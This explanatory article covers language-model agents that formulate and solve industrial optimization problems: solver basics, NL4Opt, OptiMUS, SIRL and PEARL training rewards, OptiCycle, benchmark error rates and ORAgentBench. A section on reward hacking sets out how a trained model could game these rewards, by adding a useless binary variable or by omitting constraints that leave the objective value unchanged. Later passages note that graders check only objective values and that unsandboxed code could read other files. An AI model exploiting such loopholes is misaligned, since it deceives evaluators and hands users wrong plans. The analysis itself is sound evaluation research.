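# Language-model agents that formulate and solve industrial optimization problems

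## What does a solver decide, and what is decided for it?

Mathematical optimization means writing a decision as equations and inequalities, then using a program called a solver to compute the best choice they allow. Companies use it to route trucks, schedule crews, blend fuels and set prices. *Solving Mixed Integer Programs in Practice* (2017), a slide deck from Gurobi, which makes one widely used solver, lists airlines, electrical power, gas distribution, forestry and defence among the fields of application. Specialists have traditionally written the equations, but since 2023 researchers and companies have built systems in which a general language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, turns a request in ordinary language into equations and passes them to the solver. Related systems use language models to search for new scheduling and routing algorithms.

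How much of the older arrangement remains after this change depends on what the solver did and what work people did around it.

### A plant with two products

Take a plant that makes two products, A and B. Each unit of A earns a profit of 30 and each unit of B earns 20. A unit of A takes two hours of machine time, one hour of labour and three units of the plant's emission allowance, while a unit of B takes one of each. For the coming week the plant has 100 machine hours, 80 labour hours and an emission cap of 90. In the form a solver needs, the problem looks like this:

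- maximize 30A + 20B (profit)
- 2A + B ≤ 100 (machine time)
- A + B ≤ 80 (labour)
- 3A + B ≤ 90 (emission cap)
- A ≥ 0 and B ≥ 0

A and B are the decision variables, the quantities the solver may set. The profit is the objective, the quantity the solver maximizes or, in other problems, minimizes. Each inequality is a constraint, a condition every acceptable plan must meet. The remaining numbers are data, which the solver reads but cannot change. The variables, objective, constraints and data make up the formulation.

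A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint. Making 20 units of each product is feasible, and it takes 60 machine hours and 40 labour hours, emits 80 and earns 1,000. Making 20 of A and 60 of B would earn 1,800 and use all the available machine time and labour, but it is infeasible because it would emit 120 and the cap is 90. A formulation is infeasible if no plan satisfies it, as would happen here if a contract required 90 units in total. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for such cases in the open-source solver SCIP. The tool finds a group of constraints that cannot all be met together, but could be if any one of them were removed.

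Most industrial solvers work on a standard form called the mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Hojny and colleagues define it, in slightly different notation, as minimizing cᵀx subject to Mx ≥ b and ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, where some entries of x must be whole numbers. Here x is the list of decision variables, and c holds the cost of one unit of each. Each row of M, with the matching entry of b, gives one constraint, and ℓ and u hold the lowest and highest values each variable may take. The plant problem fits this form because maximizing profit is the same as minimizing its negative. It becomes a true mixed-integer problem if the plant can sell only whole units.

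Linearity is a strong restriction. Twice as much of A must bring exactly twice the profit and twice the emissions, and no term may multiply A by B. Real plants have bulk discounts and uncertain demand, and somebody has to put these into linear form or leave them out. An opinion article from INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research (the use of mathematics to make such decisions), criticizes practically all vendors for relying on MILP and reshaping real problems until they fit.

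### How the search works

With two variables, the feasible plans form a flat area with straight edges. Profit rises steadily in one direction across it, so some corner is always at least as good as any point inside. The plant's area has four corners:

| Plan | Profit | Limits that the plan uses up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | none |
| A = 30, B = 0 | 900 | emission cap |
| A = 5, B = 75 | 1,650 | labour and emission cap |
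| A = 0, B = 80 | 1,600 | labour |

The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in the 1940s, keeps moving to a neighbouring corner as long as one is better. Starting from an idle plant, it might go to 30 units of A and then to A = 5, B = 75. The next corner earns only 1,600, so the method stops. This is safe because the area has no dents, so a corner that is better than its neighbours is also better than every other plan.

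The best plan is therefore A = 5 and B = 75, with a profit of 1,650. This can be confirmed without a search by multiplying the labour constraint by 15 and the emission cap by 5, then adding the two, which gives 30A + 20B ≤ 15 × 80 + 5 × 90 = 1,650. The left side is the profit, so no plan that meets both constraints can earn more. Solvers compute these multipliers, which economists call shadow prices, while solving the problem. For small increases, each extra unit of emission allowance would add 5 to the profit, and each extra hour of labour would add 15. The shadow price of machine time is zero because the best plan leaves 15 of the 100 hours idle.

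Whole-number requirements make a problem harder, because the best corner may call for 5.7 trucks. Rounding can break a constraint or miss the best plan, and trying every combination takes too long, since 50 yes-or-no decisions have about a million billion combinations. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes the usual method, branch and bound. The solver first solves the relaxation, which is the easier problem without the whole-number requirement. If the answer is in whole numbers, as in the plant example, the solver is done. Otherwise it picks a variable with a fractional value, such as 5.7, and makes two copies of the problem, one requiring the variable to be at most 5 and the other at least 6. This excludes the fraction without losing any whole-number plan. The solver then repeats the process on each copy, producing a tree of problems.

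The solver avoids exploring most of that tree by comparing bounds. It keeps the best whole-number plan found so far, called the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent earns 1,600 and the relaxation of some branch earns at most 1,590. A whole-number plan cannot beat the relaxation of its own branch, so the solver discards the branch. It also discards any branch whose relaxation is infeasible. The highest relaxation value among the remaining branches is a ceiling on what any plan can still earn. The gap is the difference between this ceiling and the incumbent's value, and a gap of zero proves that the incumbent is optimal.

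In a sample log from Gurobi's *MIP Logging*, the solver worked through 313,128 nodes of the tree for a minimization problem in 4.80 seconds. It found seven plans, with objective values from 157,345 down to about 40,005, and finished with a gap of zero. When Hojny and colleagues tested SCIP 10.0 on MILPs that earlier releases could solve, 888 of 1,046 runs finished within the 90-minute limit. If time runs out, the user gets the incumbent, which is often good enough in practice, and the remaining gap. Heuristic methods don't try to prove that a plan is optimal. They look for a good plan in reasonable time, whereas exact methods like branch and bound guarantee the best one but can become very slow on large problems (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models for Operations Research*).

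The proof also depends on the solver's arithmetic. According to Hojny and colleagues, almost all solvers for these problems use floating-point numbers, which are rounded, and tolerate small errors. SCIP 10.0 added an exact mode for MILPs whose data are whole numbers or fractions. In that mode, the solver can write out a certificate of its reasoning for a separate program to verify. The certificate is among the strongest evidence computing can provide, but it covers only the formulation. If the plant's engineer had left out the emission cap, SCIP could certify the resulting plan just as rigorously.

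### Four jobs

A solver only solves the formulation it is given. Somebody else has to write that formulation, check the resulting plan and carry it out before the plan changes anything in a factory.

Writing the formulation has been the scarce skill. Udell (2026), in the Stanford lecture *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, calls solvers extremely reliable and modelling the bottleneck. She reports that 81 percent of Gurobi's commercial users have advanced degrees, and one of her examples suggests why. A fashion brand wants new prices for its articles in several markets. Prices move in steps of one euro, at most a fifth of them may change, and each article has a maximum production volume. Before a solver can start, someone must decide how sales react to prices (the example assumes that a given percentage change in price always changes sales by the same percentage) and find a way to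 count changed prices using inequalities. A mistake in either step changes the problem the solver receives.

Software has long done the solving, with specialists adjusting it or designing a new algorithm when a problem proved too slow. Software and people shared the checking. A solver tests its plan against the constraints as the modeller wrote them. The modeller and the planner or manager who had asked for the plan judged whether it made sense in the plant. A production manager who saw "5 of A, 75 of B" might object that nobody resets a production line for five units. The modeller would then add the cost of resetting and run the solver again. Xiu and colleagues count this validation as a separate step, after model formulation and algorithm design, and it often sends the work back to the beginning.

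Neither their three steps nor Udell's shorter "modeling + solving" includes carrying out the plan. That fell to a shift supervisor, a dispatcher or, in some plants, a control system that took the numbers directly. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, based a safety argument on the division between calculating and executing. His essay, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, while the driver decides whether to take it. What Karnofsky calls an "agent" would make the same calculation and then act on it. He held that programmers can separate the two steps in practically all modern software, and that an AI without the second step would be far safer. One commenter replied that speed and capability give people strong reasons to hand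 over the execution too, citing autopilots and high-frequency trading. Both observations are correct, and the dispute is mostly about which arrangement people will choose.

Large organizations deliberately separate these jobs. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes planning teams that generate alternatives, decision-makers who choose among them, operational units that carry out tasks within a fixed scope and budget, and monitoring that reveals problems. A company that used a solver in the traditional way had much the same structure, and the software had one narrow role in it.

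### The closed action menu

A solver can only choose from a fixed list of variables and permitted values, its closed action menu, and this limit matters for safety. In the plant example, the menu has two entries, the amount of A and the amount of B. The solver cannot buy a machine, hire a night shift or persuade the regulator to raise the emission cap, because no variable represents these actions. It does compute that raising the cap would be worth 5 per unit, but it can only report that figure for a person to read.

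Solvers rewrite problems internally, but the rewriting never admits a plan that the original formulation excluded. Gurobi describes how its software removes variables whose values the constraints already fix, and how it adds new inequalities, called cutting planes, during the search. Every cutting plane follows from the existing constraints together with the whole-number requirement. Cutting planes rule out fractional solutions and speed up the search.

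The solver can't add options to a formulation, but whoever writes the formulation can do so easily. Gurobi gives "purchasing a new machine" as a typical use for a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1. With one such variable, a price in the objective and a term for the extra hours, the solver would weigh a purchase the same way it weighs another unit of B.

For decades, a person wrote the formulation that the solver works on. A language model alone only produces text, but it can take over this work as part of an agent, a system in which the model acts over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Software called the harness gives the model its tools, its memory and the loop of action and feedback. In optimization work, the tools typically include a solver and a means of running code. A well-designed harness runs generated code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment,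 so that faulty code cannot damage anything outside. The solver works as it did before, but the agent now writes the formulation, calls the solver and may do some of the checking. It can also carry out the plan if the harness includes the tools to do so.

### The safety claim

Fears about powerful optimizers are older than these agents. Near the end of her lecture, Udell quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. Its objective would look ordinary in a production plan. The danger lies in what it would do to achieve it. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calls this power-seeking, which he defines as active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems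 with its objectives. He contrasts this with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. People may suffer badly, but the system does not break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when humans try to correct it.

The claim is that a solver won't seek power because it can only choose values for variables that someone else has listed, and the evidence offered is that industrial planners have optimized hard for decades without seeking power. That record may be due to safe design or to narrow ability. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that strong optimization tends to reduce risk when the objective is limited in space, time and scope and penalizes resource use and side effects. Carlsmith lists control over a system's options among the possible safeguards,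 but he also expects power-seeking only from systems whose models of the world are broad enough to represent what power would bring them. He notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, has no model of anything beyond the board, and the solver in the plant example has only two variables and a handful of inequalities. If the design kept these planners safe, the same limits might also protect a more capable system. But their record is weak evidence about a language model if they were safe only because they were narrow, since the language model can describe the machine, the cap and the regulator, and now writes the list of variables itself.

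## How does a language model turn a request into a program that a solver can run?

The task took its present form in NL4Opt (Natural Language for Optimization), a 2022 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Teams wrote software that read a short business problem and produced its formulation. In *NL4Opt Competition* (2023), the organizers, Ramamonjison and colleagues, explain that they wanted to automate part of the writing needed before a solver can run, not find new ways to compute solutions. The main goal, according to *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025), was to let non-experts use a solver through ordinary language.

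Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, reprint one of the problems. A company must deliver at least 200 large tyres to remote sites. A cargo plane carries 10 tyres per trip and costs $1,000, while a truck carries 6 and costs $700. The company has $22,000. Most of the sites lack a proper airport, so there may be no more plane trips than truck trips. The company wants to make as few trips as possible. With x for plane trips and y for truck trips, the formulation is:

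- minimize x + y
- 10x + 6y ≥ 200 (tyres)
- 1,000x + 700y ≤ 22,000 (budget)
- x ≤ y (airports)
- x and y are whole numbers, 0 or more

The minimum is 26 trips, with either 12 by plane and 14 by truck or 11 by plane and 15 by truck.

The NL4Opt competition split the work into two subtasks. Software first had to label the parts of the text that matter, such as the variables, the objective and the limits, and then generate the formulation. *A Novel Approach for Auto-Formulation of Optimization Problems* (2023) scored 0.931 out of 1 on the labelling, placing fourth, and 0.867 on the formulation, placing third. The problems were short and linear, and the text included every number. The output was a formal description that still had to be turned into code. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* used GPT-4 for that step.

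### A request passes through OptiMUS

OptiMUS, by AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, covers every step from the request to the solver's answer. *ORPilot* (2026), a newer tool for the same job, cites three versions of it, dated from October 2023 to July 2024. OptiMUS divides the work among several roles, each played by a language model with different instructions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted it for a comparison of methods in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*. In their version, a Manager schedules a Formulator, a Programmer and an Evaluator for at most ten steps. All of them work on a structured state, a shared record of the problem that holds the current draft.

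The tyre request would go through roughly as follows. The record starts with the description and the data: two capacities, two prices, the 200 tyres and the budget. The Manager calls the Formulator, which adds x and y, the number of trips as the objective, and the three constraints. Next, the Programmer writes Python code that builds this formulation and calls the solver. The Evaluator then checks the result of running the code. If the program crashed because of a misspelled variable, the Manager can send the draft back to the Programmer. If the Formulator mistakenly wrote the budget as $2,200 and the solver therefore reports the formulation as infeasible, the Manager has to call the Formulator again, because better code would not help.

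The Evaluator can detect both of these mistakes from the output. If the program omits the budget constraint, however, the code still runs and the solver returns an optimal plan, so the output shows no sign of a mistake. The Evaluator could still notice the omission by rereading the request, but it is also a language model and may misread the same sentence.

In OptiMUS, the language model chooses the variables, objective and constraints and writes the code, but it does not prepare the data. Lu, Li and colleagues report in *PEARL* (2026) that the released software takes as input preprocessed files that describe the target and the data, and that it uses Gurobi for linear and mixed-integer problems.

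### Panels of experts and search trees

Chain-of-Experts, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2024, also uses different instructions to give a language model several roles, but it organizes them differently. In the version adapted by Luo and colleagues, a "conductor" selects three of seven types of expert for each problem, and a "reducer" combines their contributions into one answer. For each problem, the original software needs examples of inputs and outputs and a function signature, which fixes the names of the inputs. A person therefore defines the function's interface before the model fills in the code.

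Both systems can go wrong early. If the Formulator defines x as the number of tyres sent by plane instead of the number of trips, every later step builds on that choice. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (Astorga et al., 2024) treats formulation as a search through alternatives. The adapted version builds a tree in five layers: parameters, variables, objective, equalities, and inequalities. One branch might count trips in whole numbers, another allow fractional trips, and a third count tyres. Each partial formulation can have up to three continuations, and the search runs for eight steps.

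The search chooses branches with a rule known as UCT, which game-playing programs also use. In its standard form, the rule selects the branch with the highest value of average score + c√(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the parent, n the number of visits to the branch, and c a constant. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely visited. Unlike a solver's branch and bound, this search doesn't prove that the branches it neglects can be ruled out. The scores of partial formulations are only estimates (Luo and colleagues kept the reference answers out of the search), so the correct formulation may be on a branch that the search never extends.

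### Training on invented problems

OptiMUS, Chain-of-Experts and the tree search all use an existing language model without training it further. Other researchers train the model, which requires far more solved problems than textbooks contain. For ORLM, published in 2025, Huang and colleagues had a language model generate them. According to Chen and colleagues, the method starts from existing cases and generates new problems along with their formulations and code. The model being trained then learns to imitate these examples.

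Chen and colleagues start from the same kind of seed material, 686 cases from operations research textbooks and a list of 100 industry scenarios. In one case, a restaurant allots its 100 seats in two periods. It can fill at most 60 in one and 70 in the other, and each filled seat counts one point for customer satisfaction and one for revenue. The highest possible score is 260, reached by filling both periods to the maximum. An adviser to a real restaurant would have to decide how to measure satisfaction and how to weigh it against revenue. The exercise supplies both, so a model trained on such cases gets little practice in making those decisions.

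Models trained by imitation also do poorly on harder problems. In results that Chen and colleagues collected, an ORLM model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) solved 85.7 percent of NL4Opt problems but only 2.6 percent of those in OptMATH, a set with longer and more varied formulations.

### A solver supplies the reward

Chen and colleagues took another route, which they call solver-informed reinforcement learning (SIRL). In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need a worked solution to copy. Here each response contains some reasoning, a formulation and Python code for Gurobi, and the reward depends largely on what happens when the code runs:

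- 0.5 points if the response has the required sections in the right order
- 1 point if the code runs
- 2 points if the objective value is within 0.01 of the reference answer
- in a second stage of training, 1 more point if the answer is right and the formulation uses an advanced technique

A correct response thus earns 3.5 points in the first stage, and a wrong one that runs earns 1.5. To award the last point, a program checks the LP file, a standard text file containing the finished formulation, for binary variables, nonlinear terms or a technique called Big-M. In one test problem, a factory can make a product on four machines, each with a start-up cost, and machine A can make at most 900 units. A binary variable y can represent whether A is on (1) or off (0). If x is the number of units made on A, the constraint x ≤ 900y forces x to zero unless y is 1, and the objective includes A's start-up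 cost multiplied by y.

Training also includes a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. Chen and colleagues apply it only to the formulation and the code, so the reasoning can change more freely. Without any penalty, the share of programs for OptMATH problems that ran and returned a valid result fell from 88.1 to 72.5 percent.

They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 problems. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 62.1 percent, against 46.4 for ORLM and 61.0 for DeepSeek-V3, a general model almost a hundred times larger. The scores are not fully comparable, because they had corrected faulty benchmark answers and took the other models' scores from earlier papers or from reproductions. The gain also depends on using one particular programming library. When Lu and colleagues tested the released model on MAMO ComplexLP, a set of undergraduate-level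 problems, it solved 79.3 percent with Gurobi's own library and 2.7 percent with Pyomo, an alternative. A problem's formulation does not depend on the library, so much of what the model learned in training must have been how to write Gurobi code.

The reference answers deserve some suspicion too. No expert solved the 10,000 training problems. A language model attempted each one under ten job descriptions, such as "A seasoned operations research scientist and Python developer", and the attempts then voted. For each attempt r, the score was

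S(r) = √ψ(objective value) + √ψ(direction) + √ψ(binary variables) + √ψ(integer variables)

where ψ counts the attempts that agree with r on that feature, the direction is maximize or minimize, and the last two terms compare how many variables of each type the formulation has. The objective value of the highest-scoring attempt became the reference. This works better than voting on the objective value alone, but ten descriptions of much the same expert can share a misunderstanding. In a test on the five benchmarks with an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, ten votes raised average accuracy from 37.6 to 46.3 percent, so the winning answer was still wrong more often than right. The training answers may be better than that, since Chen and colleagues also repaired failed attempts and filtered the problems. They do not report how many are wrong.

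### Can a model game this reward?

Chen and colleagues report no cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. They mention it only as a weakness of rewards based on human preferences and describe no test for it in their own system, so I think the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

Under the published rule, a model earns the extra point in the second stage for a correct answer that uses an advanced technique, whether or not the problem needs that technique. A model could therefore earn the point by adding a binary variable that does nothing to a correct formulation. Models trained with the extra point from the start did worse on the simple NL4Opt problems (92.2 percent, against 96.3 percent with the two-stage scheme) and slightly better on OptMATH. Needless complexity might explain the NL4Opt result, but nobody checked.

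The more serious loophole is that the 2 points for accuracy depend only on the objective value. In another of the printed test problems, a company must move 1,800 units with as little pollution as possible. It may use either vans or electric vehicles but not both, and it must make at least ten truck trips. One of the printed responses leaves out the either-or rule. The minimum is 1,000 units of pollution with or without that rule, because the best plan makes ten truck trips and sends everything else by electric vehicle, so the faulty formulation would earn the same accuracy reward as the correct one. Such omissions need not be intentional, but training does not discourage them when they leave the objective value unchanged.

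Later rewards vary in how much of the formulation they check. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) rewards the format and the outcome. For problems with a numerical answer, the solver must return an optimal value close to the reference. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) scores the declared formulation separately from the code. It checks whether the model maximizes or minimizes as it should, whether the objective and constraints are complete, and whether the objective depends on the decision variables. These checks rule out some empty or malformed answers, but the correctness test that follows again compares objective values.

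### PEARL learns when to run its code

A model that answers in one pass gets no feedback on whether its code works. For the factory with four machines, one version of the SIRL model multiplied each start-up cost by the expression "x > 0". A human reader would understand the expression, but Gurobi's library rejects it and the program stops. A human modeller would see the error message and fix the line.

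Lu and colleagues trained a model called PEARL to write code, read the output and revise, for up to eight turns including the final answer. OptiMUS also revises, but it follows a procedure its designers wrote, whereas training shapes when PEARL tests a draft and when it stops. PEARL's training set has about 13,800 problems, of which experts curated about 3,800.

The reward is simpler than SIRL's. A trajectory, meaning one complete attempt with all its turns, earns 0.1 points if it contains the markers that surround tool output, 0.2 if the final code has the right format, and 1 if the objective value is within 0.001 of the reference. For each problem the model makes eight attempts, and each attempt is judged against the others:

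advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / their standard deviation

If two attempts earn 1.3 and six earn 0.3, the average is 0.55. The two successes get an advantage of about 1.6 and the six failures about −0.5, so training makes the choices in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all eight earn the same, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Lu and colleagues compared PEARL, a trained model with 4 billion parameters, with the same model before training, giving both the same tools and number of turns. The untrained model solved an average of 36.3 percent of problems across eight benchmarks, compared with 69.7 percent after training. The untrained model seldom used the tools. On MAMO ComplexLP, it ran code an average of 0.15 times per problem and solved 12.6 percent, while PEARL ran code 1.55 times and solved 76.1 percent. In the same study,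 GPT-5 averaged 71.4 percent across the benchmarks in a single pass without tools.

The training changed the kind of mistake as well as the number. Code that would not run caused 66.2 percent of the untrained model's failures but 14.3 percent of PEARL's. More than half of PEARL's failures were programs that ran and returned the wrong objective value. Many of these are probably silent errors, in which the formulation is wrong but the solver reports an optimal solution. Unlike a crash, a silent error gives the model no sign that anything needs fixing.

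For the same reason, Lu and colleagues caution that a formulation with too few or too many constraints can reach the reference value and earn the full point, and they say they did not measure how often this happens. The model can test its plan during the loop, but it writes those tests itself, so a constraint it has overlooked is likely to be missing from the tests too. Unlike a human modeller, it cannot ask the person who made the request what they meant.

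### OptiCycle and OptiState: one model in a loop

In October 2026 Luo and colleagues asked how far a loop of this kind gets with no extra training and no division into roles. Their simpler harness, OptiCycle, follows three equations:

- aₜ ~ M(· | q, C(Hₜ))
- (sₜ₊₁, oₜ) = E(cₜ, sₜ)
- Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ‖ (aₜ, oₜ)

At step t, the model M reads the request q and a shortened version C of the history H. It then draws an action a at random (written ~) from its possible outputs. The action consists of a stated purpose and some code c. The environment E runs the code in a Python session with current state s, which changes the state and yields an output o, such as an error message or an objective value. The harness adds the action and the output to the history, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the model submits a valid answer or has used its ten code turns.

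The Python session stays open throughout. In the tyre problem, a model that had mistakenly entered 2,200 as the budget could correct that one constraint and solve again without rebuilding the rest of the program.

OptiState adds a written formulation, which the model drafts before any code runs:

z₀ = (z_set, z_param, z_var, z_obj, z_con)

The five parts are the sets, the parameters, the variables, the objective and the constraints. For the tyres, the set would be the two types of vehicle, the parameters would be the capacities, prices, number of tyres and budget, and the variables would be the number of trips by each type. The model can edit any part later and change the code to match. When it submits the formulation, the harness checks only that it is readable and has all the required fields, so a formulation that left out the budget would pass.

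Luo and colleagues tested both harnesses on nine benchmarks with 2,634 problems. They used 11 variants of Qwen, a family of openly available models, with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. Each model attempted each problem between 4 and 64 times, depending on the benchmark. For two of the models they also adapted six existing methods. These are the average scores in percent for most of the methods, including Reflexion, a general technique in which a model writes tests, runs its program and revises it, here at most once:

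| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Chain-of-Experts | 43.5 | 51.4 |
| Search over formulations | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| OptiMUS | 52.6 | 60.7 |
| Reflexion | 49.1 | 60.9 |
| OptiCycle | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| OptiState | 64.2 | 67.5 |

With the 9-billion-parameter model, feedback from running the code produced most of the improvement, and the written formulation added 2.3 points. OptiMUS's elaborate division of labour did no better than Reflexion's single revision. With the smaller model, Chain-of-Experts and Reflexion did worse than a plain single pass.

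I treat the ranking of the methods with some caution because Luo and colleagues adapted the competing systems themselves, gave each method a different budget, and report no margins of error. But using more text does not explain OptiCycle's win. It used about 11,800 tokens (word fragments read or written) per attempt, while OptiMUS used 31,600 and OptiState used 84 percent more than OptiCycle.

The gain from execution feedback is much better supported, since it appears in every Qwen model above one billion parameters. It was largest for Qwen3-14B, which rose from 17.5 to 67.0 percent. Because the smaller Qwen3-8B, from the same generation, scored 58.0 percent in one pass, the larger model's low initial score was most likely due to code or format errors, which a feedback loop can repair. The written formulation helped less consistently. It raised Qwen3.5-4B from 36.8 to 56.4 percent but made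 almost no difference to Qwen3-8B.

All these scores share the weakness of the rewards, because the grader doesn't check the plan itself. It accepts an answer if the objective value matches the reference within a small tolerance, or if the model correctly reports that the problem is infeasible or unbounded (meaning that the objective can improve without limit). If a model omits the airport rule in the tyre problem, the solver sends everything in 20 flights, and the grader rejects the answer because the reference value is 26. If the model omits the budget, the minimum is still 26. The solver may then return 13 flights and 13 truck trips, which cost $22,100, and the grader marks this as correct although it exceeds the company's budget. Luo and colleagues list checking feasibility and constraints as future work.

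### What is left to the model

The designs differ less in who writes the formulation than in what surrounds it. From the competition onward, software chose the variables, the objective and the constraints. The newer systems add control over the data, the code and the order of work:

| Design | Data | Code and solver | Order of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL4Opt entrants | taken from the text | no code | fixed |
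| OptiMUS | supplied in prepared files | model writes code for Gurobi | model schedules the roles |
| Chain-of-Experts | inputs fixed by a function signature | model writes code to fit the function | model selects the experts |
| Search over formulations | model extracts the parameters | model writes the code | fixed search rule |
| ORLM, SIRL | taken from the text | model writes a complete program | one pass |
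| PEARL | taken from the text | any Python code, choice of solver | model chooses when to run and stop |
| OptiCycle, OptiState | taken from the text | any Python code, several solver libraries | model chooses when to run and stop |

A language model can change the problem as much by misreading the data as by making a mistake at any other step. Misreading the budget in the tyre problem as $2,200 makes the problem infeasible, which somebody will notice, but misreading it as $220,000 effectively removes the constraint and may go unnoticed.

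The code column also covers the solver settings. A program that calls a solver can set its time limit and the gap at which it may stop, and these settings determine how good a plan has to be before the search ends. PEARL's scoring compares the objective value of the best plan found with the reference, and does not require the solver to have proved that plan optimal.

"Any Python code" is the broadest permission in the table. The solver can still set only the variables in the formulation, but the program that calls it can do whatever Python can do on that machine, including reading files or opening network connections if nothing blocks them. Lu and colleagues run PEARL's code in a sandbox, with 120 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory per call. Luo and colleagues run theirs as ordinary processes on the host computer, each in a temporary directory, and do not copy the grading files there. A temporary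 directory does not, on its own, stop a program from reading files elsewhere on the computer. A benchmark problem about tyres gives a model little reason to use this freedom for anything except modelling, and neither group reports that a model did.

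## How often do these agents deliver a correct and usable plan?

OptiCycle's average score of about 65 percent, like most published scores in this field, comes from short written problems that each have a single number as the reference answer. These scores are a poor guide to how well agents handle real planning work, because the problems are tiny and many of the reference answers are wrong.

### Errors in the textbook problems

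Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, had 11 experts look for errors in seven widely used sets of problems. At least three experts checked each error. To measure problem size, the researchers also had a language model formulate every problem and counted the variables and constraints.

| Benchmark | Problems | Average variables and constraints | Faulty problems (minimum) |
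| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL4Opt | 289 | 5.6 | 26.4% |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 14.1 | 54.0% |
| MAMO EasyLP | 652 | 7.1 | 8.1% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 211 | 13.4 | 23.7% |
| ReSocratic | 605 | 7.5 | 16.0% |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 5.6 | 21.7% |
| ComplexOR | 37 | 6.0 | 24.3% |

That makes roughly 400 faulty problems out of 2,163. Some descriptions contain a logical error, such as a missing limit that lets the objective improve forever. Others define their data too poorly to be solved, and some problems have a wrong reference answer. A wrong reference answer can lower a score by failing a correct formulation, or raise it by passing one that repeats the mistake. If every fault in NL4Opt changed the answer, a perfect modeller would score at most 73.6 percent.

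Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues, correct a benchmark's faulty answers before testing, so two papers may report NL4Opt scores based on different answer keys. Deleting the faulty problems doesn't help much with IndustryOR, because at most 46 problems would remain and each would count for more than two percentage points of the score.

The tyre problem has two variables and three constraints, which is about average for NL4Opt. Its text states every number and rule. But a company's data usually sits in several files, and some of its rules may be known only to the people who work there.

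### ORAgentBench: 107 tasks with hidden validators

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) gave agents 107 tasks that are closer to a planner's job. In each task, the agent works in a sandbox with a written brief, several data files and a required format for the plan. It has 45 minutes to formulate the problem and write a program that computes a plan, usually with the SCIP solver. The program then has five minutes to run. A separate validator program, which the agent cannot see, checks the finished plan against the task's requirements and scores its objective value.

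Of the 107 tasks, 49 were based on research papers and application studies, 19 on operational scenarios and 10 on public datasets. The other 29 came from IndustryOR, the set with the highest error rate. Li and colleagues gave those problems new data and rules, had an agent attempt each draft to expose mistakes in the task, and had people review the result. Eight of the 107 tasks take place in stages. In one, the agent decides which container bookings a shipping line should accept. New bookings and disruptions arrive twice, and the agent may not undo commitments to ships that are about to leave.

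Li and colleagues tested fourteen configurations, each consisting of a model and a harness. Eleven models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, and three OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. The best was GPT-5.4 in Codex, which passed 35.51 percent of all tasks and 20.59 percent of the hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 34.58 percent, one task fewer, and the weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, passed 14.02 percent. In numbers of tasks, GPT-5.4's results were:

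| Difficulty | Tasks | Feasible plans | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Medium | 41 | 28 | 16 |
| Hard | 34 | 11 | 7 |
| All | 107 | 61 | 38 |

### What a pass requires

GPT-5.4 produced 23 feasible plans that did not pass, because a plan must also be good enough. Li and colleagues compare it with a reference plan and, where they have one, a bound that no plan can beat. The quality of a feasible plan is

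q = ½ × (1 + g/W), cut off at 0 and 1

where g is the plan's improvement over the reference (negative if the plan is worse) and W is the distance from the reference to the bound. A plan that equals the reference scores 0.5. To pass, a plan needs more than 0.4, so it may fall short of the reference by less than a fifth of W.

Suppose the reference plan costs $1,000,000 and the lower bound on any plan's cost is $950,000. W is then $50,000, and a plan passes if it costs less than $1,010,000. If the bound is $990,000 instead, the limit drops to $1,002,000. The rule is therefore strictest when the reference cost is closest to the lower bound. When the two are nearly equal, a separate formula applies, which would allow only about $700 of extra cost with a tolerance of 0.05 percent.

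Many companies would use a plan that costs one percent more than necessary, so the pass rate understates how often the agents produced something usable. The feasibility rate is a better measure of usability. It was 57 percent for GPT-5.4, which produced no feasible plan in 46 of its 69 failures.

Some plans below the threshold do contain a real mistake, however. In one task, a city chooses cycling projects to improve access to jobs and services, and the value of a trip falls with its length, more steeply after 20 minutes. Qwen3.6 Plus, a model from Alibaba, wrote a formula in which the first 20 minutes did not reduce a trip's value and the steeper decline never applied. A 30-minute trip counted as 0.85 when it should have counted as 0.35. The resulting plan broke no constraint, but the agent had maximized the wrong quantity. It reported an objective value of about 301 million for a plan that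 was actually worth 205 million, compared with 216 million for the reference.

### Why the agents failed

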